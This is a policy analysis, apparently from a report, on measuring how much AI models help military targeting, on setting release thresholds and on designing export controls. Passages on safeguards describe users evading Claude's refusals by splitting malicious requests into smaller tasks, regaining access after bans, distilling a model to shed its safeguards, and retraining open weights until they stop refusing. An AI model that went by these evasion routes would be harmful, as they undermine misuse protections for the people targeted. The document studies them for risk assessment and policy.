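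Maven replaced several separate systems, which suggests that this kind of redesign can happen. Amdahl's law still holds afterward, but an evaluator who assumes the old process is fixed will underestimate the possible improvement. Crediting the language model with the whole redesign would overstate its effect. If the headquarters could have merged its systems without the model, the 45 minutes saved on transfers are not part of the model's uplift.

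Dropping the 15-minute check as well would cut the total to 21 minutes, making the process 4.8 times as fast as the original. The temptation to drop it grows as the other steps shrink, because the check's share of the total time rises from 15 percent in the old process to 42 percent in the redesigned one. Grossman and Goldman (2026) write in *From Data to Victory* that Israel seemingly gave AI more autonomy in strikes by requiring less human confirmation. US targeting doctrine still requires such checks before a strike, so a force that follows it keeps at least part of this delay.

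In 2003, Patriot air-defence batteries working in a largely automatic mode shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq, killing three aircrew. Kane and Chaudhry cite this as an example of what can happen when people stop questioning a system. An evaluator should report speed gains from removing a check separately from those made with the check in place, along with the change in errors. A headquarters might also shorten the queue for legal review without removing anyone's judgement, by hiring more lawyers or having a model assemble their files.

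### When the adversary has the tools too

Uplift measures how much a model improves one force's performance, but the outcome of a war depends on both sides. Suppose a model raises Blue's output from 60 targets a day to 70, and Red's from 20 to 30. The table gives the ratio between the two sides' outputs.

| | Red without the model | Red with the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Blue without the model** | 3.0 | 2.0 |
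| **Blue with the model** | 3.5 | 2.3 |

Blue does better with the model whatever Red does, so a commander who measures uplift will rightly want it. But Blue's lead is smaller when both sides have the model than when neither does. Phetmanee proves the general rule that the ratio moves in favour of whichever side multiplies its output by more. A weaker force may have more room to do this, provided it has enough sensors and weapons to use the extra targets.

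How widely each side uses its tools matters as much as how good they are. If an excellent model gives a tenth of Blue's headquarters a 50 percent gain, Blue's average gain is 5 percent. If a mediocre model gives 60 percent of Red's headquarters a 20 percent gain, Red's average gain is 12 percent. Grossman and Goldman similarly argue that a "good enough" model in service beats a better one still in the laboratory.

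Phetmanee's proof assumes that neither side interferes with the other's process, which is unrealistic in war. Grossman and Goldman expect each side to corrupt the other's data and to plant in advance ways to disable its computers. A staff that was cut because of AI may then have nobody left to do the work by hand. Evaluators should therefore also measure output after the model fails and compare it with what the staff could do before the cuts.

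Enemies also change their tactics. In 2024, Ukraine fitted drones with software that locks onto a target in the camera image, so jamming the radio link no longer stopped them. Grossman and Goldman write that Russia regained an advantage in 2025 with drones that communicate through fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam. Neither technique needs a general-purpose model, but the sequence suggests that an advantage measured in a study may last only about a year.

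A successful tool can look like a failure if the enemy adapts to it. If the crew of the rocket truck learns that its enemy has become faster and starts moving every 30 minutes on average, the chance of catching it after 81 minutes drops to 7 percent, below the 19 percent before the model was introduced. But a crew that moves twice as often has less time to fire. To detect this benefit, an evaluator would have to count the rockets launched as well as the trucks destroyed.

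## Setting thresholds for releasing a model

A developer has to decide how to release a model long before anyone can know its effect on a war. The developer can publish the weights for anyone to download, offer a hosted service with safeguards that block some requests, restrict access to customers it has checked, or not release the model. Setting thresholds means writing down in advance which test results will rule out which options, so that the decision is tied to evidence.

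Leading developers have done this for biological weapons and a few other dangers, but apparently not for conventional weapons, surveillance or targeting.

### What company frameworks cover

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect in July, sets four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could commit sabotage, and one concerns automated research. Weapons development appears only as an example of a field where automated research could upset the balance of power. To cross the automated research threshold, a model would have to replace or dramatically speed up large teams of top researchers, so a model that let a small group find twice as many people would fall far short. For now, Anthropic tests for this threshold only in research on AI itself.

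The gap is partly deliberate, because the policy covers catastrophic risks, such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and Anthropic leaves other harms to its usage rules. Better targeting tends to bring many small advantages, and each is likely to be too small to meet that definition even if the total is large.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. According to the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a "High" rating in biology requires tighter security, as well as safeguards against misuse before outside release. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that its approach was still based on the framework. The 2025 frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon also focused on cyberattacks and on some or all CBRN weapons, with additions such as automated AI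 research. Companies revise these documents often (Anthropic did so four times between April and July 2026), so anyone relying on them should check for a newer edition.

Extending an existing threshold to targeting would not be simple. Gupta and colleagues found that most frameworks require an uplift study to involve non-experts and test whether a model helps them produce and deploy a weapon reliably. Those requirements would exclude both trained intelligence analysts and the task of finding a person. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons is a better precedent because it concerns a well-funded team with recent PhDs.

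### Usage rules and classifiers

Companies also have rules about what customers may do. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans work on weapons, including software for targeting and fire control. It also bans battlefield management, tracking people without their consent, and unmasking anonymous users to harm or surveil them. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page from a service that tracks changes to such terms, dates the current version to November 12, 2026.

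Unlike a threshold, a usage rule forbids a purpose regardless of which model the customer uses or how that model performs on tests. It therefore doesn't help a developer decide whether a new model is too capable to release widely. It also works only if the developer can see what customers are doing.

In 2026, Anthropic added classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check traffic and block some of it, to help enforce the rules. Anthropic describes the new classifiers as covering high-yield explosives and weapons development. It is less clear how much intelligence work they cover, such as linking accounts or compiling files on people. Anthropic expects them to be imperfect because the same engineering has civilian uses, and its announcement included no figures for how many harmful requests they miss or how many legitimate ones they block.

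Earlier safeguards had mixed results. In one surveillance case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user but was less consistent when the user divided the work into smaller tasks. A test that sends a model one openly malicious request at a time would therefore overstate how well its safeguards work.

### Laws and government tests

State law largely leaves the same gap. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks. The law defines these as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. The harm must also come about in one of three ways: a model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, commits a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. A model that helps a person choose targets for ordinary weapons would probably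 fall outside all three. The framework Anthropic published to comply covers cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, sabotage and loss of control.

The overlap is unsurprising because, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes, company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Even Anthropic's proposal for a federal law would not close the gap. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that developers test for four risks, which The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists as biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research. Three months later, the company published evidence that models can help locate people and write software for weapons.

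Government institutes in the United States and Britain have published tests of general and cyber capabilities, but apparently none on targeting. Governments that use these models for targeting have good reason to test them and keep the results secret, so classified tests may well exist, but a developer can't base a release decision on results it hasn't seen.

### A candidate threshold

The following threshold is for one misuse, finding out who is behind anonymous accounts. The numbers are invented.

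| Part | Candidate setting |
|---|---|
| User | Teams of four people with no intelligence training, using public data. A second trial uses trained analysts |
| Task | Work through invented case files for a day, deciding which accounts belong to the same person |
| Baseline | The best open-weight model on the test date. The developer also reports results with the tools of 2023 |
| Size of effect | 25 percent more correct files a day than with the best open-weight model, with no rise in the share of wrong matches |
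| Certainty | For a hosted service, the best estimate must be below 25 percent, with a new test every three months. For open weights, the whole 95 percent confidence interval must be below it |
| Response | The least restrictive form of release that passes |

Anthropic already uses a fixed-date baseline like the second one here in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The baseline is what a team could do with only the best models of 2023.

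The condition about wrong matches keeps a model from passing or failing on speed alone, but it would also let through a model that doubled the number of correct files while slightly raising the share of errors. Such a model would be more useful to a careless security service and more dangerous to innocent people, so the developer should send any result like that to a review instead of treating it as a pass.

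Statistics can't justify the limit of 25 percent. Someone has to judge how much extra searching the people at risk, and those who protect them, could withstand. It would be better for a government or an independent body to make that judgement, since the developer earns money from a release.

The response depends on which version of the model stays below the limit:

- Open weights: the model passes with its safeguards removed.
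- General access: the model fails without safeguards, but the hosted version passes with them.
- Restricted access: the hosted version fails too, but the developer can reliably separate legitimate customers from others.
- No release: the developer can't separate them, or can't protect the weights.

Security matters even if the developer never releases the model. Someone who steals the weights gets the same model they would have gotten from a public release, so a developer with poor security should also plan for the result without safeguards.

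### One model, two releases

Suppose a developer runs this trial on a new model. The group testing the hosted service includes people skilled at bypassing safeguards, and they can switch to the open-weight model whenever the service refuses a request.

| Tools | Correct files a day | Change from best open-weight model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2023 | 8 | | |
| Best open-weight model | 20 | | |
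| New model, hosted with safeguards | 21 | +5% | −5% to +15% |
| New model, safeguards removed | 30 | +50% | +35% to +65% |

The new model passes as a hosted service but fails as an open-weight release. The decision about hosting should rest on tests of the hosted version, because the developer controls the classifiers and can close accounts. Someone who downloads the weights can run them without the classifiers and train the model further until it stops refusing, so the decision about open weights should rest on the result without safeguards, however well the model behaves at release.

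The two forms of release also differ in how long a mistake lasts. Suppose somebody finds a way round the hosted model's safeguards, the developer takes 14 days to block it, and another company publishes an equally good open-weight model after 180 days. Until then, a hostile team using the hosted service gains ten files a day for 14 days and one a day for the other 166, or 306 in all. With open weights, it gains ten a day throughout, or 1,800.

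If the equivalent model were only 30 days away, the figures would be 156 and 300. Hosting would still prevent about half of the extra files, but that half would be a much smaller number. A developer therefore needs to estimate how long its lead will last as well as how large it is.

A developer may discover after release that its trial underestimated the gain from using the model, perhaps because a better prompt doubles it. The developer can then change or withdraw a hosted model, but it can't recall copies of published weights, so the candidate threshold requires more certainty for open weights. If the trial had measured a gain of only 10 percent for the model without safeguards, with an interval from −10 to +30 percent, the developer could have offered the model as a hosted service while collecting more data, but could not have published the weights.

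Hosting a model is only partly reversible, though. By the time Anthropic banned the weapons cell in Yemen, the cell had built an offline simulation toolkit that did not depend on Claude. In a biology case, the operator of a platform that resold access regained access within days of a ban. Companies can also copy a hosted model's abilities by training their own models on its answers (distillation). Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges used for this between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, and warned that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to the copy. If a copy is likely to appear as an open-weight model in three months, the developer should use three months as its lead in the calculation.

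### Early warnings and safety margins

A full human trial takes months, so a developer that starts one only when a model seems dangerous will finish too late. The developer needs an early-warning level below the limit, and should begin the trial and prepare stronger safeguards when a model reaches that level. In 2024, Anthropic turned one of its thresholds, for models that can act autonomously, into a "checkpoint" of this kind. Reaching the checkpoint led to more testing and faster preparation, but did not automatically require stricter safeguards.

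The distance between the early-warning level and the limit is the safety margin. It has to allow for improvements after the test and for abilities that the testers failed to draw out:

$$A = T - gm - e$$

- $A$ is the early-warning level and $T$ is the limit, both measured as a percentage gain over the best open-weight model.
- $g$ is how many percentage points the gain could rise each month as people find better tools and settings.
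- $m$ is the number of months for which the decision has to hold.
- $e$ is an allowance for weak elicitation.

For a hosted model that the developer tests every three months, with $g$ at 2 and $e$ at 5, the level is 25 − 6 − 5 = 14 percent. Published weights stay in use, and outsiders keep improving them. If their improvements add one point a month and the decision has to hold for a year, the level is 25 − 12 − 5 = 8 percent. Better rival models may shrink the gain, but a developer should not count on that before it happens.

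These quantities are hard to estimate. Anthropic's first policy called for a buffer based on a sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of training methods. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that its evaluations in one area were not designed to establish that buffer and that it could not confidently predict one with its techniques. The company dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024. It also moved from testing every three months to every six, because the shorter interval had favoured frequent tests over thorough ones.

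### Does a precise number suggest false certainty?

Critics of precise thresholds can point to this history. A limit of 25 percent depends on an invented task, a choice of participants and a guess about what society can withstand, so it is less scientific than it looks. A developer could also adjust any of these until its model passed. Anthropic has largely given up fixed lists of required safeguards for future models and now asks whether a developer can make a strong argument that the risk is low. It concedes that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a strong argument.

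Relying on judgement instead of numbers has problems too. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research. But it said that this was increasingly difficult to rule out and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". Outsiders will find a subjective assessment even harder to challenge than a number, and the company making it wants to release the model.

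A numerical limit is probably still worth having, as long as it prompts a review and doesn't decide the release by itself. If a result exceeded the limit, the planned release would stop until the developer had published a written case and an independent reviewer had examined it. A result below the limit would not prove the model safe, since the trial covers one task. The developer should decide on the task and the analysis before testing, and show whether a limit of 15 or 35 percent would have changed the decision. Neither would have in the worked case, because the gain was 5 percent with the hosted model and 50 percent with the unprotected one.

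### Journalists, rescuers and lawful defence

A journalist who checks where someone filmed a video uses the same skill as an analyst looking for a rocket launcher. A rescue team may need it to find a lost person who has posted a picture. Anthropic's policy exempts journalism that does not serve a banned purpose, but a classifier can use only the conversation, so it often can't determine the purpose.

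Anthropic faced this problem in biology and concluded that where nobody can reliably identify a user's intent, a classifier "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm", and that only trusted users should have the most advanced biological capabilities. It already releases its top model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which its *System Card* (2026) describes as the same model with different levels of safeguards. A developer could similarly vet newsrooms and rescue services and give them a version with fewer restrictions on working out where images were taken.

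But checking identities favours established organisations. A small human rights group working under a repressive government may be unable to prove who it is, or afraid to, while that government's security service can easily produce official documents. A release trial should therefore include legitimate users as well as simulated hostile ones. If safeguards remove most of the gain for both, the developer should report that as a drawback and try to design narrower safeguards.

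A trial can estimate how much a model would help an army, but it cannot determine which armies should have that help. Anthropic allows itself to adjust its restrictions for government customers when it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. A company that makes such exceptions is making a political choice and should publish its reasons.

### Does one company's restraint matter?

If an equally good open-weight model exists, refusing to release another one protects nobody. Anthropic used a broader form of this argument when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. GovAI notes that the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic now argues that if careful companies stopped alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks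 the whole industry should do.

The argument is sound when the alternatives are equal, but it is also convenient for a company that wants to keep selling, and every company can make it about the others. Anthropic has some rules to limit abuse. If the comparison with rivals is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. The company must also describe how its models compare with competitors' and what it has done to warn the public. A threshold for targeting could adopt these rules and also require the developer to test the rival model on the same task. Using the same task matters because, in Anthropic's own tests, open-weight models nearly matched Claude at locating people from their posts but were further behind on photographs.

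Cases of misuse give mixed evidence on whether a developer's restraint limits the help that users get. The biology platform that got around Anthropic's ban used a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse, so Claude's refusals may have done little to hinder the platform's users. A researcher working on bird flu used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, among Anthropic's weakest models, because classifiers blocked such work on the stronger ones. Anthropic judged that this researcher got much less help as a result. The Chinese developer Zhipu gave up trying to copy the cyber abilities of Claude Fable when safeguards got in the way, and switched to an older Claude model and a rival American model. These are Anthropic's accounts of its own safeguards, but they suggest that restraint can push users towards weaker tools even when it doesn't stop them.

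### The case for open release

CSIS makes a defence case for open weights, arguing that armies can run the models locally and choose among contractors to maintain them. An army that has the weights can retrain the model on classified data as conditions change and investigate failures directly, and it may not need to certify an outside developer. CSIS compares access to the weights with access to an aircraft's technical data. The US Army turned down a helicopter bid that was $3.6 billion cheaper because the bidder did not meet the Army's requirements for open designs, and chose one that offered full access to the technical data needed for maintenance.

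The Pentagon's break with Anthropic has strengthened this argument since CSIS published it. Removing Claude from classified systems took months, and the dispute began over terms the supplier could impose. With open weights, the Pentagon could have kept the model running and argued about the contract later. An armed force has an obvious interest in not depending on a supplier with the power to object, though some people will see that power as a useful check on a government.

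Competition is another reason to release model weights. Training a leading model costs so much that a few companies could come to dominate the market, and CSIS points to the consolidation of American shipbuilding and aerospace as a warning. Open models give smaller firms something to build on and give governments more bargaining power. They also let outside researchers look for flaws without the developer's permission. If American companies stopped publishing weights, users might turn to Chinese models. Open models would still be available, but American influence would shrink.

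CSIS calls its evidence preliminary and asks for estimates of the effects on cost and supply. Those estimates would also help in deciding whether to release a model. An armed force can get some of the military benefits without the weights being published, because a developer can license them privately and let the force retrain the model and hire other contractors. Private licensing would do much less for small firms, independent researchers, or countries that the developer chooses not to serve.

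The candidate threshold would still allow many open releases. A model that adds little to what people can already download would pass, and one that fails could pass later, once equally capable open models exist. Its developer could use the delay to warn online platforms and the people most at risk, then publish the weights. The developer would also have to keep reporting the comparison with 2023, because a long series of permitted releases could still make anonymous people much easier to find.

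## Setting thresholds for export controls

A release threshold applies only to the models of a single developer. A government can bind every company under its jurisdiction and restrict the chips that a foreign rival needs to train or run its own models. But governments are slow to write and withdraw export rules, while the best alternative to a given model can change within months.

### What a state can control

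| What the state restricts | What the restriction affects | Estimate the decision needs |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, whether sold or rented remotely | How good a model the rival can train, and how much work it can do with one | Uplift from the models the rival could train or run with these chips, compared with what it can manage on its own and smuggled chips |
| Model weights | Whether the rival can run a closed model privately and retrain it | Marginal uplift over the best open-weight model, with safeguards removed |
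| Access to a hosted model | Whether the rival can send it requests | Marginal uplift of the hosted version, with safeguards, over the best model the rival can run itself |
| Technical help | How well the rival connects a model to its data and procedures | Output of a staff with outside engineers, compared with the same staff and model without them |

The estimate for chips is the hardest because nobody can test a model that a rival hasn't trained yet. An evaluator has to guess how good the model would be and then how much it would help an analyst, and the errors in the two guesses compound. Technical help is easier to test but gets little attention. If the software around a model matters as much as the Pentagon official with the four-hour task suggested, losing the engineers who build that software could hurt a rival more than losing the best model.

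### US law in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the Export Administration Regulations, which cover civilian goods with military uses. Two long-standing sections depend on who will use the item. Section 744.21 requires a licence to export certain listed items to China if the exporter knows they are for a military purpose or a "military end user". That term includes the armed services, the national police, and anyone whose work is meant to support military uses. Section 744.22 covers military intelligence organisations in China, Russia, Iran and some other countries, and applies to every item under the regulations. Section 744.6 also restricts the help that Americans may give such organisations, even when it involves no exports.

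These sections don't automatically cover a listed company's subsidiaries. BIS issued a rule in September 2025 to extend several end-user controls to affiliates, but suspended it that November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension to January 10, 2027.

The chip rules depend mainly on performance and destination. BIS used to presume that it would refuse licences to send advanced AI chips to China. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) changed this on January 15 to case-by-case review for the Nvidia H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. The limit is a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. There is also a limit on memory bandwidth. The exporter must certify, among other things, that:

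- shipments of the product to China and Macau will be no more than half of what US customers receive;
- the sale will not delay orders from US customers;
- a US laboratory will test samples from each shipment;
- the sale does not breach the rules on military users;
- the buyer will screen its own customers to stop banned parties from using the chips remotely.

BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in another country that it could not have imported. BIS (2026) narrowed this gap with a rule that took effect on November 19. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), anyone supplying advanced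 chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Linked data centres count as one, and existing services have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for qualifying US-owned buyers.

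Under the two rules, BIS reviews a Chinese company's application for H200s case by case if the chips are for use in China, but refuses by default if the company wants them for a data centre in Malaysia. If the concern is military use, this looks backwards, since China's armed forces can take over a data centre at home far more easily than one abroad.

No US rule now applies specifically to model weights, though sending closed weights to a Chinese military intelligence unit would still require a licence. The regulations do not cover published weights. They also mostly do not cover the use of hosted models, because BIS has long held that no export occurs when foreigners use software on an American server without being able to download it. Wiley notes that the November rule narrows that position but does not overturn it. A company that knowingly set up a service for a foreign military intelligence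 unit could still be subject to the restrictions on helping such units.

### What the November limit catches

The limit of 12 million TPP corresponds to about 570 chips rated just below the January limit. A cluster of that size has a peak speed of 7.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second with 16-bit numbers. At 40 percent of that speed, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take more than ten years. The limit is therefore low enough to stop a company from training a leading model in one rented data centre.

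It does much less to stop anyone from using a model. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 200 billion operations to process one token, or word fragment. Even at a tenth of its peak speed, the cluster could process some 32 billion tokens a day. The typical case file in Anthropic's account-linking test had about 37,000 words, or roughly 50,000 tokens, so the cluster could process more than 600,000 such files a day. An AI agent that rereads and reasons would get through far fewer, but still more than most intelligence services could act on. Processing continuous video from thousands of cameras takes much more computing power, so a shortage of chips could limit that work directly.

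For desk work, chip controls affect military uplift mainly by delaying better models. They are unlikely to stop a state from running the models it already has.

### Allied and Chinese law

The US rules reach well beyond American exporters, so allies can bear the costs of rules they did not write. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule keeps the worldwide scope of a provision that requires a US licence for certain foreign-made chips because they depend on American technology.

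The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation can require a licence for unlisted goods if they are for military use in a country under an arms embargo. A separate provision addresses surveillance technology that a buyer may use for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. This provision is closer to the Malian case than anything in the US chip rules, but it covers only products specially designed for covert surveillance, which probably excludes a general-purpose model. The Netherlands and Japan have concentrated their controls on the machines that make advanced chips.

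China has its own export controls on both users and technologies. In December 2024 it banned exports of dual-use goods to US military users. Since 2020 it has also required permission to export some speech, text and recommendation technologies, but this has not prevented Chinese developers from publishing the weights of their best models. Anyone assessing a US control on a closed model therefore has to take these free substitutes into account.

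### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) describes it as expanding controls on both chips and model weights. The rule would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and it sorted countries into three tiers for access to chips.

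Exporters were due to start complying with the Diffusion Rule on May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration told officials not to enforce it, so the control on weights was never enforced. According to Kharon, the administration objected that the rule downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status". It focused more narrowly on China instead, and expected exporters to find out who China's military intelligence users were. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists the guidance that accompanied the change, including a policy statement on chips used to train AI models. The November 2026 rule formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, along with the legal category it had created for weights. But it also added licence requirements for five trading partners, which imposed a smaller version of the kind of burden the administration had objected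 to.

### Training compute as a proxy

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed on December 4 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including some that advanced the frontier. If the export-control threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations had survived, it would have missed all of those models, though Anthropic's tests and misuse cases show that Claude models can help locate people and write weapons software. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also said that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high, so a regulator relying on them might have misclassified several models.

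Vladimir Nesov points out in a discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) that the statement could be true even if the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. In that case, the threshold might have covered Anthropic's best model for locating photographs, but it would probably still have missed some of the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models that governments misused.

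Training compute is also an unreliable way to rank models. GPT-5 was state of the art when OpenAI released it in August 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that it took less compute to train than the earlier GPT-4.5. OpenAI had put more effort into post-training, the stage in which a model learns to reason and carry out tasks. Epoch AI considered this pattern temporary and expected GPT-6 to use more training compute.

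A threshold based on what a model learned in its initial training would miss differences in capability that appear later. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 were almost equally good at predicting text after initial training. On Anthropic's index of finished models' capabilities, they scored 130, 133 and 140. Even that index would be too general for an export decision, because models rank differently on different targeting tasks.

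A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a government would have to lower its threshold from 10<sup>26</sup> to about 10<sup>25</sup> operations within two years to keep covering models with that ability. The lower threshold would also cover many more models with no particular military value.

Training compute still has a practical advantage, since a developer knows the planned figure before training starts and no one has to test the model to find it. A government could reasonably use it to decide which models to test first. But compute is a poor measure of military value, so a model below the compute threshold should still be fully tested if it does well on a quick version of a targeting task.

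### Capability or end user

A capability-based control covers any model that improves people's work by more than a stated amount, while an end-user control covers a buyer regardless of what the model can do.

| Basis | Accuracy | Cost | Enforceability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Misses efficient models and catches large harmless ones | Low | Good for domestic developers who keep records, poor abroad |
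| Capability | Measures the ability itself, but only on the tested tasks | High, with new trials as models and substitutes change | Fair while the developer keeps the weights |
| End user | Aims at the harmful use, but misses hidden buyers | Low for uninvolved customers, though sellers must screen everyone | Weak once a buyer can resell chips or access |

Customers who secretly buy for a military are hard to screen for because they are rare, like rocket launchers in satellite images. Suppose a cloud company has 10,000 foreign customers, of whom 50 secretly work for a military. A good screening process catches 40 of those and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others, or 199 companies. Five in six flagged customers are innocent, and ten military customers get through. If one of those ten resells access to the 40 that were caught, the control achieves almost nothing.

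Capability tests don't have this weakness, but they can't show whether a model's user is a rescue service or an artillery unit. Their results also vary by task. Based on Anthropic's results, a control might be justified for working out where photographs were taken but almost pointless for locating people from their posts.

It would make sense to use a trial to decide which models need a licence, and the buyer's identity to decide who gets one. This limits the cost of screening to models that improve targeting or intelligence work. A government could choose the effect size that triggers the licence requirement as a developer would for a release, but the baseline should be the best model that the particular foreign user can obtain and run, which may differ between Iran and China.

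### What a delay is worth

A control on a closed model usually buys time, because the rival will have an equally good substitute some months later. The benefit ends when the substitute arrives, but the costs continue until the government repeals the control:

$$N = (1-q)\,d\,L - c\,T$$

- $N$ is the net gain from the control.
- $L$ is the lead, the number of months until the rival has an equal substitute.
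- $T$ is the number of months the control stays in force, which is at least $L$ here.
- $d$ is the harm that the model would do each month in the rival's hands, beyond what the rival can already do with its existing tools.
- $q$ is the share of that harm that leaks through the control.
- $c$ is the monthly loss to allies and industry.

In an invented example, $d$ is $300 million a month, perhaps the cost of extra defences. A broad ban lets 40 percent of the harm through and costs industry $70 million a month and allies $30 million. A control on military users alone lets 70 percent through, because many hide behind civilian companies, but it costs only $20 million a month in total.

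| Net gain, $ million | Lead of 6 months, in force for 6 | Lead of 6 months, in force for 12 | Lead of 3 months, in force for 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad ban | 1,080 − 600 = **480** | 1,080 − 1,200 = **−120** | 540 − 600 = **−60** |
| Military users only | 540 − 120 = **420** | 540 − 240 = **300** | 270 − 120 = **150** |

The broad ban is slightly better than the narrower control if the lead is long and the government repeals the ban on time. Otherwise the ban loses money, while the narrower control still produces a gain. A three-month lead is close to the gap on a general index in early December, though the lead on a targeting task could be longer or shorter.

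The uplift estimate enters the calculation through $d$, so it has to measure marginal uplift. For the hypothetical cell that checks tips, total uplift was four times marginal uplift. An official who overstated $d$ by the same factor would value the year-long ban at a gain of $3.1 billion instead of a loss of $120 million.

The formula leaves out some important effects. A delay of a few months could be worth far more than $d$ indicates if a war began in that time. But a ban may also prompt the rival to invest in its own models and chips, which would shorten the lead next time. Customers who switch supplier may not come back. Chip controls can also stay effective longer than controls on models, because a country that lacks advanced factories may need years to build them.

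### How controls leak

Resellers are the oldest route around export controls. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) cites an estimate by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, that is a million chips. A tenth of them working together could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about a month, so leakage on this scale would matter for training models as well as running them. The estimate comes from a single firm, and the chips may be spread among too many owners to work together.

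Officials also have trouble policing resale. In November, House Democrats asked for records on the Megaspeed case, a Singapore chip investigation involving Nvidia, as lawmakers examined whether US officials had mishandled the investigation (EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026)).

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, transfers abilities without moving chips or weights. The 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba would contain about 150 billion tokens if the answers averaged 1,000 tokens each. Training an existing model with 100 billion active parameters on them would take roughly 9 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, about a thousandth of the old compute threshold for controlling weights. A cluster at the November limit could do it in less than four days, so the training would stay within both the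 chip limit and the compute threshold.

The copy is unlikely to match the original at everything, since it learns mainly from the questions the company asked. To estimate how much of the copy's military ability came from the original, an evaluator could test the copy and the open-weight model it started from on the same targeting task. The gain in the copy's score would be an upper estimate, because the copy's developer will usually have made other improvements too.

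Export law can do little to stop distillation as long as using a hosted model doesn't count as an export. Developers can close the accounts used for it, but resellers can open more. Open-weight releases undermine the control most, because a released model that narrows the gap reduces the control's benefit in every country at once.

### Three export strategies

Supporters of strict control doubt that anyone can separate civilian from military use in a country where the state can demand help from any company. They also point out that chips are easier to count than software and that few companies can make the best ones. If AI speeds up AI research, a small lead in computing power could grow, which would make a delay worth much more than in the example. Anthropic drew on its targeting tests to argue for protecting democracies' advantage in chips. Strict control works worst where the rival already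 has a substitute, and it is expensive. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled in the first weeks of the November rule, though companies that obtain licences may recover some of it.

The case for exports is that a country that builds its services on American chips pays for American research and has less reason to develop its own. BIS describes promoting "the global adoption of American technology" as an aim alongside security. The January rule fits this strategy because it lets China apply for good chips but withholds the best and caps the volume. However, dependence gives the supplier real leverage only if the supplier can cut the customer off. A government can stop a hosted service in a day, but it can't recall a chip that has already shipped, and the buyer can use that chip for years while building a replacement. On this reasoning,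 renting out computing power under supervision should give more leverage than selling H200s, yet the November rule makes renting harder.

Controls aimed only at military users do the least damage to trade and are the easiest to defend to allies. They also fit the evidence on uplift better than a general ban, because the same gain is welcome in a hospital or a rescue service. But they depend on identifying the user, which is hard. Anthropic linked the Chinese air-defence planner's Claude account to military research institutions only after investigating what its owner was doing. The suspension of the affiliates rule makes it even easier for military users to hide.

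For targeting and intelligence work, the present evidence supports restricting access to closed models by user rather than banning whole countries. The best open-weight models are nearly as good on some tasks, so a country-wide ban would cut off civilian customers while denying military ones very little. There is much less evidence about chip controls, because no public study has estimated how much worse a rival's analysts would perform in two years if its developers had fewer chips.
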